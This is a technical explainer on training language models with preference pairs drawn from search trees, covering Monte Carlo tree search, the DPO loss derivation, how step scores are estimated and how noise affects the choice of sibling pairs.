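# Preference optimisation from search trees: sibling negatives and graded labels

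## Search trees, pairwise comparisons and the DPO loss

Preference optimisation from search trees trains a language model on its own attempts at a problem. A search program has the model write several possible next steps, follows each one to see how it turns out, and scores it. Training then makes the higher-scoring steps more probable relative to the lower-scoring ones.

The approach combines Monte Carlo tree search with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The search method dates from 2006, when it raised computer Go players from average amateur to advanced level. It later became the core of DeepMind's AlphaGo, according to the survey *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues, 2021). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO as a loss that trains a model directly on pairs of texts, one marked better than the other. Within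 a year, *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (Xie, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) and *Chain of Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2024) took such pairs from search trees.

### The model as a policy, the problem as a tree

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could follow the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of a sentence's tokens gives the probability of the whole sentence. In reinforcement learning, the study of how to act for reward, a probability distribution over possible next actions is called a policy. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model being trained, where $\theta$ denotes its adjustable parameters. The loss measures change relative to the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before training.

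A state is the prompt plus all the steps written so far, and a step is one unit of writing or action that leads to the next state. The right step size depends on the task. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) used a word or two for crosswords, a line of arithmetic for number puzzles and a short plan for creative writing. As a rule of thumb, they wanted steps small enough for the model to produce varied candidates and big enough for someone to judge their prospects. In *SIPO* (2026), which trains agents that look things up, a step is a stretch of reasoning that ends in a tool call or an answer, and the search tool's output is added to the state. Smaller steps allow finer guidance, but Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLM Meets Tree Search* that they also increase the number of branches and the computation required.

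A state can have many possible next steps, so the continuations of a prompt form a tree with the prompt at its root and a state at every node. Alternative steps sampled from the same state are siblings. To judge how good a state is, the search can complete it to a final answer and check the result. Such a completion is called a rollout. As it runs, the search updates each node's value, $Q$, which estimates how good the outcome will be after the step leading to that node, and its visit count, $N$, which is the number of times the search has passed through it.

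### Two ways of searching

In tree-of-thought search, a program prompts a model for several candidate steps from a state, then uses a different prompt to have it rate how promising each resulting state looks. The program drops the low-rated states and repeats the process from the rest. A breadth-first version keeps a fixed number of states at each depth, while a depth-first version follows the most promising branch until it finishes or scores too low, then returns to the parent and tries another. Yao and colleagues' clearest test was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to reach 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, a first step might be 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. The model rated each candidate sure, maybe or impossible three times, and the search kept the best five. In that 2023 experiment, GPT-4 solved 74 per cent of 100 games with the search and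 4 per cent when it wrote a single chain of reasoning. Around 60 per cent of the single chains failed at the first step.

Monte Carlo tree search proceeds in many short rounds and uses the results of earlier rounds to decide where to look next. Each round starts by selecting: the program walks down the tree from the root, at every state taking the step with the best combination of node value and novelty. At the edge of the known tree it expands, adding at least one new node, and from there it rolls out to a final answer. Last, it backs up the result, updating the value and visit count of every node on the path. The classic selection rule, known as UCT, picks the step

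$$a^*=\arg\max_a\left[\,Q(s,a)+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}\,\right],$$

where $s$ is the state, $a$ a step from it, and $C$ a constant that sets how much the search explores. The second term shrinks as a step collects visits, so promising branches get most of the attention and neglected ones still get an occasional look. Xie and colleagues used a relative of this rule, PUCT, which also multiplies the bonus by the probability that the policy gives the step.

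Both kinds of search take a lot of computation. According to Yao and colleagues, tree-of-thought search generates 5 to 100 times as many tokens as a single chain. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) reports that Monte Carlo tree search takes more computation than sampling a batch of answers and keeping the best, but reaches higher accuracy. Training on a tree is appealing because the policy keeps much of the benefit of search without running a new search for every question. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues measured the time saved on two sizes of Llama 2 and on Mistral 7B, all released the year before. Tree-of-thought search averaged about 45 minutes a question and the trained models about 47 seconds, which is 57.5 times faster. The trained models' average accuracy was slightly higher than that of search for two of the models and slightly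 lower for the third.

Preference pairs built from a search tree are useful only if the tree's scores are accurate. Wei and colleagues conclude in their survey that search helps mainly where the final answer can be checked reliably, as in mathematics and programming. When scores track correctness poorly, more searching can lower accuracy. A policy trained on such a tree would presumably learn the same errors.

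### Three siblings

Take a single state from which the search has tried three steps, A, B and C.

| Step | Visits $N$ | Successes | Node value $Q$ | Reference probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |

A success is a visit whose rollout ended in a correct answer, and a node's value is its successes divided by its visits, though other scoring rules exist. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of tree search with neural networks, also uses win and visit counts as inputs to UCT. To keep the arithmetic short, the reference probabilities add up to one, as though the model could write only these steps, although a real model could write many others.

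Before training, the policy's most likely step is B, although A has the highest success rate. UCT also takes visit counts into account. With the exploration constant $C=\sqrt2$, the usual first setting, it scores steps A, B and C at 1.40, 1.41 and 1.54, so the next visit would go to step C, which has the lowest success rate so far. That rate is based on only four visits, so one more success would raise it from 0.25 to 0.40, whereas one more success for step A would raise its rate only from 0.75 to 0.76.

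### From a reward to a loss

Before DPO, the standard way to learn from human preferences had two stages. Engineers fitted a reward model to people's comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to train the policy against it. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do both with one loss. Their derivation starts from the aim of the second stage. Write $x$ for the text so far, $y$ for what the policy writes next, and $r(x,y)$ for the reward. The aim is to find the policy that maximises

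$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy and is zero when the two agree. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalises this movement. Without such a penalty, the policy could drift to texts on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

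This problem has an exact solution. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})-r/\beta$. Now define

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The quantity to minimise becomes the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, minus $\log Z(x)$. The policy doesn't affect $Z(x)$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. The optimum is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward.

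If the three siblings' node values serve as rewards and $\beta=0.1$, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, then $Z$ is about 605 and the optimal policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.896, 0.098 and 0.006. Even a reward gap of a quarter has a large effect, because it is divided by 0.1 before exponentiating.

With real text nobody can compute $Z(x)$ cheaply, because it sums over everything the model might write. The way round this is to run the formula backwards and express the reward through the policy:

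$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)+\log Z(x)\big].$$

The remaining ingredient is a model of comparisons. Bradley and Terry published theirs in 1952, and it makes the chance that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ depend only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

With node values as rewards, A would beat B with probability $\sigma(0.25)$, or about 56 per cent. Substituting the expression for the reward into this model makes $\beta\log Z(x)$ appear once for each text and cancel. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can supply. Write $\rho(y)=\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ for the factor by which training has multiplied a text's probability. Calling the chosen text $y_w$ and the rejected text $y_l$, and fitting the policy by maximum likelihood, gives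 the DPO loss for one pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)\big).$$

Each of the two terms in the bracket is an implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$. It is positive if training has made the text more probable than under the reference policy, and negative if less probable. The margin, $m$, is the implicit reward of the chosen text minus that of the rejected text, so the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$. At the optimum above, the margin of A over B equals the difference between their node values, 0.25.

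The cancellation works only if both texts follow the same $x$, which is true of siblings by definition but not of steps from two different states. However, comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant shared by all continuations of the same $x$, so a pair of siblings can show which step is better but not whether their common state was worth reaching.

Rafailov and colleagues compared whole answers. Their 2023 tests used models of up to 6 billion parameters, and on summaries of forum posts GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the DPO model's summary to a human-written one about 61 per cent of the time. The figure for PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning method of the day, was 57 per cent. Zhang and colleagues carried the same loss over to single steps by putting the state in the place of the prompt and two siblings in the place of the answers. For A chosen over B, it reads

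$$-\log\sigma\left(0.1\log\frac{\pi_\theta(A|s)}{0.3}-0.1\log\frac{\pi_\theta(B|s)}{0.4}\right).$$

### How hard a pair pulls

Training changes the parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient of the loss, which is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[g_w-g_l\big],$$

where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities that the policy gives the chosen and rejected texts. The appendix to Rafailov and colleagues' paper swaps the chosen and rejected texts in this derivation, but the formula in their main text is correct. The bracket pushes the probability of the chosen text up and that of the rejected text down, and the factor $\sigma(-m)$ sets how strongly. This factor is close to 1 when the policy has the pair badly in the wrong order, one half when the margin is zero, and close to 0 when the margin is large. Pairs that the policy still gets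 wrong therefore influence training more than pairs it already separates well. The weighting seems to matter, since the model's text could degenerate when Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without it.

How fast the influence fades depends on $\beta$. At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so the margin between A and B is zero and the weight is 0.5. Suppose training then moves the three probabilities to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A has doubled and B has halved, but with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is only 0.14 and the weight is 0.47. For the weight to fall to 0.1, the odds of A against B would have to grow by a factor of $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion. This is more attainable for a step of fifty tokens, where the difference between the log-probabilities has to change by an average of 0.44 per token. Even so, a pair keeps affecting the policy long after the policy has the order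 right.

The derivation also assumes that the labels are noisy in the way the Bradley-Terry model describes. If A beat B in 56 per cent of comparisons, the loss on that pair would be lowest at a margin of 0.25, and training would stop widening the margin there. If a tree marks A as chosen every time, no comparisons push the margin back down. The loss then has no minimum and keeps falling as the margin widens, whether the search found A far better than B or only slightly better.

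Whoever builds the pairs must make two decisions that the formula does not settle. The first is which sibling to reject when A is the chosen step. B succeeded half the time and the reference policy favours it, while C did worst but had only four visits. Xie and colleagues rejected the sibling with the lowest node value, while Zhang and colleagues rejected every sibling outside the paths that the search selected. The second decision is what kind of label to attach. A binary label records only that A is better, so it is the same whether B or C is rejected. A graded label keeps the values 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25 for A, B and C, which preserves the fact that A's lead over C is twice its lead over B.

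## How the tree scores each step

The node values of A, B and C are success rates, but other search programs also use the model's confidence in its own work or scores from a second model.

### From final answers to step scores

A program can usually check only a finished answer, and the search has to turn that one result into scores for all the steps that led to it. Xie and colleagues start by giving every state $s$ a reward,

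$$R(s)=O(s)+c(s).$$

The outcome $O(s)$ is 1 if the state ends in a correct answer, −1 if it ends in a wrong one, and 0 if it is unfinished. The confidence $c(s)$ is the probability the model gives to the option "correct" when prompted to assess the solution so far. Since $c(s)$ lies between 0 and 1, a correct answer scores between 1 and 2 and a wrong one between −1 and 0, so a wrong answer always scores below a correct one.

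A step's own reward is the change it makes to $R$. If step $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, the rules are

$$r(s,a)=R(s')-R(s),\qquad Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\frac{\sum_a N(s,a)\,Q(s,a)}{\sum_a N(s,a)}.$$

The constant $\gamma$, which is at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the average node value of the steps tried from it, weighted by visits. Because the search visits promising steps more often, the average gives more weight to the better continuations.

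Suppose the model's confidence is 0.5 at the state that A, B and C share and 0.7 after step A. The search has tried two ways of finishing from the state after A. One reaches the correct answer with confidence 0.9, and the other reaches a wrong answer with confidence 0.4. Their rewards are $1.9-0.7=1.2$ and $-0.6-0.7=-1.3$. If the search visited the first three times and the second once, and $\gamma=1$, the state after A is worth $(3\times1.2-1.3)/4=0.575$. Step A itself earns $0.7-0.5=0.2$, so its node value is $0.2+0.575=0.775$.

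When $\gamma=1$, the rewards along a path add up to the $R$ of its last state minus the $R$ of its first, so A's node value is the average $R$ at the ends of its branches, 1.275, minus the 0.5 of the shared state. The values of B and C subtract the same 0.5, so the order of the siblings depends only on the average $R$ at the ends of their branches. Confidence partway along a branch can change the order only if $\gamma$ is below 1 or if the search has not yet followed the branch to an answer.

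The resulting scores can differ widely between steps to which the policy gives nearly equal probabilities. In one of Xie and colleagues' search trees, for a question about balancing the equation for burning methane, the policy gave two candidate last steps probabilities of 0.380 and 0.388, but their node values were 0.71 and −0.45.

*MASPRM* (Yazdani, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule to score messages between cooperating AI agents. Each visit to a node scores 1 if the final answer is correct and −1 if it is wrong, and the node's value is the average of these scores. A success rate of $p$ therefore becomes $2p-1$, so A, B and C score 0.5, 0 and −0.5. This change of scale keeps the order the same and doesn't affect binary labels, but it doubles the gaps between graded labels unless someone rescales them.

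### Success rates, verdicts and marks

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two ways to turn a count of successes into a score. Soft estimation uses the success rate as the score, while hard estimation gives a step 1 if any of its rollouts succeeded and 0 if none did. Under hard estimation, A, B and C all score 1, so the tree contains no pair to train on. Hard scores also depend on how many rollouts are run. A step that leads to a correct answer one time in ten has a 57 per cent chance of scoring 1 after eight rollouts and a 97 per cent chance after 32.

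The verdicts of tree-of-thought search, such as "likely" or "impossible", need no rollouts, so they take little compute, and they work even where no program can check the final answer. But three verdicts with two possible words give only four possible totals, so many siblings will tie. Repeating the question averages out errors that vary between replies, but it doesn't help if the model makes the same error about a state every time.

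Long pieces of writing have no final answer to check, so *LongDPO* (Ping, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) had a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, mark each candidate passage from 1 to 5 on seven principles, and used the average as the passage's score. Unlike a success rate, this score describes the text already written rather than what tends to follow it. The team examined 1,000 of the resulting pairs and found that many of the chosen passages had low scores. The best of a few siblings can still be bad, and a binary label hides this. The judge therefore criticised chosen passages that scored 2.5 or less, and the model rewrote them using the criticism.

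### What a node value measures

Yazdani and colleagues define the true node value as the expected final reward after a given step, over the continuations that the search would produce. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, this is the probability that the policy, continuing from that step with the search, gets the answer right. A different policy could therefore have a different node value for the same step.

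Whether the step is correct is a separate matter, because later steps can repair an error or introduce a new one. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, describe this with two probabilities. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the reasoning contains no unresolved error after step $t$. If $b_t$ is the chance that the step breaks valid reasoning and $f_t$ the chance that it repairs invalid reasoning, then

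$$p_t=(1-b_t)\,p_{t-1}+f_t\,(1-p_{t-1}).$$

Suppose step A contains a slip, step C is correct, and three steps follow each. The work after A is easy, and each step has a 40 per cent chance of repairing an error and a 5 per cent chance of making one. The probability that the reasoning is valid starts at 0 and rises to 0.40, 0.62 and 0.74. The work after C is hard, and each step has a 10 per cent chance of repairing an error and a 40 per cent chance of making one. The probability starts at 1 and falls to 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30. If valid reasoning leads to the correct answer and invalid reasoning doesn't, the wrong step scores 0.74 and the correct step 0.30, close to the 0.75 and 0.25 in the running example. A pair with A chosen and C rejected would then train the policy to make the slip.

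Errors of this kind are common on hard problems. For *ProcessBench* (2024), people checked each step of solutions written by language models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5 per cent contained a wrong step on the school problems of GSM8K and 18.8 per cent on the competition problems of MATH. On two harder sets, the shares were 32.2 per cent (OlympiadBench) and 51.8 per cent (Omni-MATH). A search tree would count each of these solutions as a success for every step on its path, including the wrong ones.

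*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested how rollouts mislabel steps, both by marking correct steps as wrong and by marking wrong steps as correct. Ding, Shi and colleagues ran eight rollouts from each step of the ProcessBench solutions with each of four open models, and compared the first step from which no rollout succeeded with the first error that people had marked. Correct steps were labelled wrong mainly on questions that the rollout model seldom solved. *GenPRM* (2025) describes the same problem and varies the number of rollouts with the difficulty of the question. How wrong steps came to be labelled correct depended more on the model. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which was good at correcting mistakes, this happened mostly on questions that the model usually solved. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) adds that models that reflect on and revise their work make this worse, since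 a later correction hides the mistake.

One of Ding and colleagues' remedies is to divide a step's success rate by the policy's success rate on the whole question, capping the result at 1. If the policy solves the example question half the time, A and B both rise to 1 and C rises to 0.5. This makes sense for a label meant to indicate "correct", but it removes A's lead over B, which a preference pair would need.

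The difference between success and correctness matters more for some uses than for others. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained process reward models, which score every step of a solution, on labels from different sources. On ProcessBench they mainly measured F1, which here combines the share of flawed solutions in which a model finds the first error with the share of sound solutions that it passes. Training on rollout labels for 860,000 solutions gave an F1 of 40.1, while training on human labels for 264,000 gave 56.5. When the same models picked the best of eight finished answers, the one trained on rollout labels was slightly more accurate, averaging 65.9 per cent against 64.9. Taking the most common of the eight answers was more accurate than using either model, at 66.2 per cent.

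There is a reasonable case for using the unadjusted node value in preference training. If the aim is to make this policy answer correctly more often, a correct step is of little use when the policy can't finish the solution from it, and a wrong step does little harm when the policy usually recovers. The case is weaker when people will read and rely on the reasoning, because the policy learns to write wrong steps that don't harm the final answer. It also weakens as training continues, because a more capable policy might be able to finish from C, but the old pairs will already have taught it to avoid C.

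### How much is chance

A success rate from a few rollouts is also a rough estimate of the policy's true chance of success. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) treats the number of successes as a random draw and warns that a model trained to match the observed rate may fit the noise. The standard error of a rate $Q$ from $N$ independent rollouts is $\sqrt{Q(1-Q)/N}$, which is 0.11 for A, 0.18 for B and 0.22 for C.

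If the three observed rates were the true ones and the search were run again with the same visit counts, the difference between A and B would average 0.25, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.11^2+0.18^2}\approx0.21$. Zero is 1.2 standard errors below that average, so under a normal approximation the order of A and B would reverse about 11 per cent of the time. For A and C the difference is 0.50 and the standard error 0.24, so the order would reverse only about 2 per cent of the time. The normal approximation is fair even with so few visits. Exact binomial probabilities for A and B give a reversal in 9 per cent of cases and a tie in another 6 per cent.

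Real search trees differ from this calculation because their visits aren't independent. The search returns more often to continuations that have worked, so later visits to a step tend to succeed more often than earlier ones. A step whose first visits fail by chance may also get few further visits, which would keep its score low. C, with one success in four visits, could be such a step.

Pairing the highest-scoring step with the lowest is riskier than it looks from these figures. By this calculation, A and C are much less likely to be in the wrong order than A and B, but that assumes someone picked the two steps before seeing their scores. Picking them because of their scores changes the odds. Suppose eight siblings each lead to a correct answer exactly half the time, and each is scored with eight rollouts. The standard error of each score is 0.18, and the highest and lowest of eight normal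 draws lie on average 2.85 standard errors apart. The highest and lowest scores therefore differ by about 0.5, and are typically near 0.75 and 0.25, the scores of A and C. Since all eight steps are equally good, there is nothing to learn from this pair, and luck decides which step becomes the chosen one.

A rule that pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring siblings will find a wide gap in almost any large set, and sampling more siblings without more rollouts for each widens the part of the gap that comes from noise. With a binary label, the order of the pair may be random. With a graded label, the recorded gap is also too large on average, even when the order is right. If the siblings' true success rates vary about as much as the rollout noise, half of the measured gap is noise. Requiring a minimum gap doesn't remove the problem, because the luckiest and unluckiest scores are the most likely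 to pass. Fresh rollouts from the two selected steps would give an unbiased estimate of the gap, because they weren't used to select the pair.

More rollouts per step also reduce the noise. With 50 rollouts each, four equally good siblings would show an average gap of only about 0.15. But the standard error falls with the square root of the number of rollouts, so halving it takes four times as many. In a comparison in *Beyond the First Error*, running eight completions from each of about a million steps took roughly 23,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, and halving the standard error would have taken about 92,000.

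In their arithmetic experiments, Xie and colleagues ran only five rounds of search per step, with five siblings at the first step and three at later ones, so each candidate first step got about one visit on average. With a single rollout each, two siblings with true success rates of 0.75 and 0.50 would tie half the time, and the worse one would score higher one time in eight. Xie and colleagues soften each label in the loss according to the visit counts, but when outcomes tie, the siblings' ranking depends on the model's confidence.

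### The model as its own judge

Xie and colleagues tested how useful that confidence is by comparing two versions of their prompt. In both, the model receives a question and a proposed solution and judges whether the solution is "logically heading in the correct direction". The standard version also includes the reference answer, so part of the task is to compare the solution with that answer. The other version omits it.

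The measure was AUC, the percentage chance that a randomly picked correct solution scores higher than a randomly picked wrong one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50.

| Test set | AUC with reference answer | AUC without |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.7 | 62.0 |
| MATH | 76.6 | 48.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (science exam questions) | 65.2 | 55.8 |

Without the reference answer, the model's confidence was modestly useful on school mathematics but slightly worse than guessing on competition problems. Even with the answer, the model got about a quarter of the comparisons on the two mathematics sets wrong. The model was Mistral 7B, from 2023, and a current model would probably judge its own work better. The pattern is still a concern for the method, because self-evaluation was least reliable on the problems where the policy most needed guidance.

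Most of the search's accuracy therefore comes from checking outcomes. Before any preference training, search guided by outcomes alone found a correct answer to 84.4 per cent of GSM8K problems, and adding self-evaluation raised this to 85.8. On ARC-Challenge, it raised the figure from 82.5 to 83.0. Reference solutions made a much larger difference to the labels. When Xie and colleagues included worked solutions in the search, the accuracy of the training signals rose from 81.2 to 97.9 per cent, but this requires having worked solutions for the training problems.

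A larger model can judge the steps instead. In the experiment on label sources, Zhang and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct label the steps of the 860,000 solutions they had labelled with rollouts. A reward model trained on its labels reached an F1 of 46.5 on ProcessBench, between the results for rollout and human labels. Its errors were mostly lenient. On Omni-MATH, it passed 95.4 per cent of sound solutions but found the first error in only 22.3 per cent of flawed ones. Such leniency would mainly reduce the number of usable sibling pairs, since a judge that passes both siblings gives no reason to prefer either.

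Judges and rollouts make different mistakes, so agreement between them is evidence that a label is correct. The team kept only the solutions where both methods put the error in the same place, about 40 per cent of them. Training on this smaller set worked better than training on all the rollout labels and roughly as well as training on all the judge's labels.

### Scores that merge several aims

*LongDPO* averages seven marks, so a high mark on one principle can make up for a low mark on another. That may be acceptable for a story, but it's harder to accept when safety is one of the aims, because detailed instructions for causing harm can be very helpful to the person who asked for them.

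Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*, designed a reward for this case. They score a final answer for helpfulness, $H$, and safety, $S$, each from −1 to 1, with $S$ positive for safe answers and negative for unsafe ones. They wanted every safe answer to beat every unsafe one. Helpfulness should raise the reward of a safe answer and lower that of an unsafe one. And when only one of the two aims is in play, the search should behave as if it were using that aim's score alone. The simplest formula they found that meets all three conditions is

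$$R=S\cdot H+2S=S\,(H+2).$$

The bracket always lies between 1 and 3, so the reward has the same sign as $S$. The reward is $H+2$ when $S=1$ and $S$ when $H=-1$, which satisfies the third condition. The model in training rates its own final answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and as either safe ($S=1$) or unsafe ($S=-1$). A safe answer gets a reward from 1 to 3, and an unsafe one gets from −1 to −3, with the lowest reward going to the most helpful unsafe answer.

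This guarantee covers final answers but not the steps that lead to them, because a node value is an average. One step might always lead to a safe but useless refusal, worth 1. Its sibling might lead to a safe, fully helpful answer, worth 3, 80 per cent of the time, and to a harmful, fully helpful answer, worth −3, the other 20 per cent. The sibling's node value is $0.8\times3-0.2\times3=1.8$, so the search ranks it above the refusal step. The riskier step has the higher value until a third of its answers are unsafe. To put safety first at every step, a designer would have to back up the two scores separately or make the penalty for unsafe answers much larger.

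Zhang and colleagues ran 200 rounds of search per prompt with four children at each state, far more than Xie and colleagues, and kept a pair only if the gap in value between the two steps and the better step's value both passed a threshold. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for three rounds. Its score on StrongReject, a test of resistance to harmful requests, rose from 0.41 to 0.88 out of 1 under two methods of attack, and its win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a general-purpose test, rose from 25.6 to 38.7 per cent. Some of the improvement came from earlier fine-tuning on reasoning that GPT-4o had written, which alone brought the two scores to 0.65 and 31.2 per cent. The ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a method, varied the data mix, the kind of pair and the number of rounds but not the reward formula, so how much the formula contributed is unknown.

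Another way to stop a high score on one aim from making up for a low score on another is to score a step by its weakest aspect. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Multimodal Reasoning via Worst Dimension Optimization*, did this for questions about images, where a tidy argument can rest on something that isn't in the picture. A judge model marks each step on several criteria, and the team rescales the marks to between 0 and 1. Suppose the judge marks A and B on two criteria.

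| Step | Fits the image | Logic | Equal-weight average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The chosen step is A under the average and B under the minimum, so the same marks produce opposite training pairs. Calculation cannot settle which rule is right, because that depends on the criteria. If A misreads the image, its good logic is worthless and the minimum gives the better label. If both criteria are matters of degree, as with style and brevity, the average may be closer to what people want.

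Lv and colleagues measure how far each mark $v_j$ falls short of an ideal point and penalise the largest shortfall, a method known as Chebyshev scalarisation. They also subtract a small multiple of the sum of all the shortfalls. After the first update their ideal point is the same for every criterion, and for steps with the same number of criteria the rule then amounts to ranking by

$$\min_j v_j+\rho\sum_j v_j,\qquad \rho=0.1.$$

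A scores $0.35+0.13=0.48$ and B scores $0.60+0.12=0.72$, so B still wins. The sum separates steps whose lowest marks are equal. A single mistaken low mark reduces both the minimum and the sum, so the sum cannot protect a good solution from such a mark, although Lv and colleagues also intend it to.

Taking a minimum brings back the problem of extremes. If a judge's marks scatter around the same true value with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lower of two marks is on average 0.06 below that value, and the lowest of five is 0.12 below it. A step marked on more criteria will therefore tend to score lower even if it is no worse. In Lv and colleagues' method, the number of criteria varies from step to step.

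It is hard to tell from the experiments how much using the minimum helps. With the same number of rollouts, the Chebyshev search found solutions with higher lowest marks than a weighted-sum search did, but this is expected because it was optimising those marks with the same judge. On M3CoT, a test of reasoning about images, the full method reached 79.7 per cent accuracy and the version with weighted-sum search reached 75.3. The full method ends with DPO training, and the paper's table doesn't show whether the weighted-sum version does too. If it does, using the minimum raised accuracy by 4.4 points. Otherwise, the fair comparison is with Chebyshev search before DPO, which scored 73.6, 1.7 points below the weighted-sum version.

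## Choosing the rejected step among siblings

Sibling steps make natural training pairs because they follow exactly the same text. If step A leads to correct answers more often than its sibling B, neither the question nor the earlier reasoning can explain the difference, so the pair isolates a single decision. Pairing whole answers is less precise because a failed answer often contains only one bad step, and rejecting all of it also lowers the probability of the sound steps. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, makes this argument for agents that operate websites. The book reports a loss of about 6.5 per cent in success rate from pairing whole attempts, a figure taken from earlier work rather than the book's own runs.

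Even siblings may differ in length or formality as well as in the decision, and the loss cannot separate wording from substance.

The $k$ siblings at a state form $k(k-1)/2$ possible pairs, which is 3 for A, B and C and 45 for ten siblings. A pairing rule determines which pairs to keep.

### From siblings to pairs

In *Chain of Preference Optimization*, Zhang and colleagues wait until the tree-of-thought search has finished, then mark every step on a selected path as chosen and reject each sibling that lies on no selected path. If the only selected path runs through A, the pairs are A over B and A over C. If it runs through B instead, the pairs are B over A and B over C, even though A has the higher node value, because the rule doesn't use the scores at the fork directly. The rule has the advantage of labelling early steps after the outcome of the selected path is known. Its drawback is that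 a path is a single continuation, while a node value averages over many.

Xie and colleagues prefer the sibling with the highest node value and reject the one with the lowest, which pairs A with C and leaves B unused. This gives the widest gap in value available at that state, although chance makes the gap look larger than it is.

Another option is to set a minimum gap. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stepwise Domain Knowledge-Driven Reasoning Optimization and Reflection Improvement*, ran tree search on legal exam questions and kept a pair only if the chosen step's value exceeded the rejected step's by at least $\delta$. They did this because a small gap may reflect an unfinished search rather than a real difference in quality. For the success rates of A, B and C, $\delta=0.3$ keeps only the pair with A chosen over C, while $\delta=0.25$ keeps all three pairs.

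The margin has to suit the scale of the scores. Liu and colleagues score a wrong answer as −1 instead of 0, which doubles the gaps between steps' scores, so every pair would pass a margin of 0.3. STAIR also requires the chosen step itself to score well. A minimum success rate of 0.6 for the chosen step would remove the pair B over C, because B fails half the time.

For each step on a path to a correct answer, Liu and colleagues sampled rejected steps from its siblings, from other branches at the same depth and from the rest of the tree, in the ratio 2:1:1. Matching the depth stops the model from telling chosen and rejected texts apart by how far along they are. But pairs that aren't siblings differ in several steps at once, so they don't isolate one decision.

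*FastMCTS* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule. It treats a step as bad only if the search has run several rollouts through it and none succeeded, and it pairs that step with a sibling that has led to a correct answer. A, B and C have all succeeded at least once, so the rule makes no pairs from them. If C had failed all four times, it would be the rejected step in a pair with A and in another with B.

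Four failures are still weak evidence that a step is bad. A step that succeeds a quarter of the time fails four times in a row in 32 per cent of cases, and ten times in a row in 6 per cent. The rule reduces the risk of rejecting a useful step, but by how much depends on how many failures count as "several".

When each sibling has had only one rollout, and some rollouts ended well and others badly, Li and colleagues cannot tell which step caused a failure. They then make a continuation pair, which compares everything written after the fork. This case is probably common in their trees. Each tree had about 33 rollouts, and the program kept every step of every rollout as a node, so most steps would lie on only one rollout.

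Li and colleagues took the pairs from trees generated by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and used them to train the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, which they had already fine-tuned on correct solutions from the same trees. Average accuracy on eight English-language mathematics tests rose from 55.6 to 56.6 per cent. About half of that rise came from the SAT test, where the scores are consistent with a set of 51 questions, so the gain there would be two more correct answers. In this experiment they did not compare the rule with another pairing rule or with further fine-tuning of the same length, so the result is little evidence about the rule itself.

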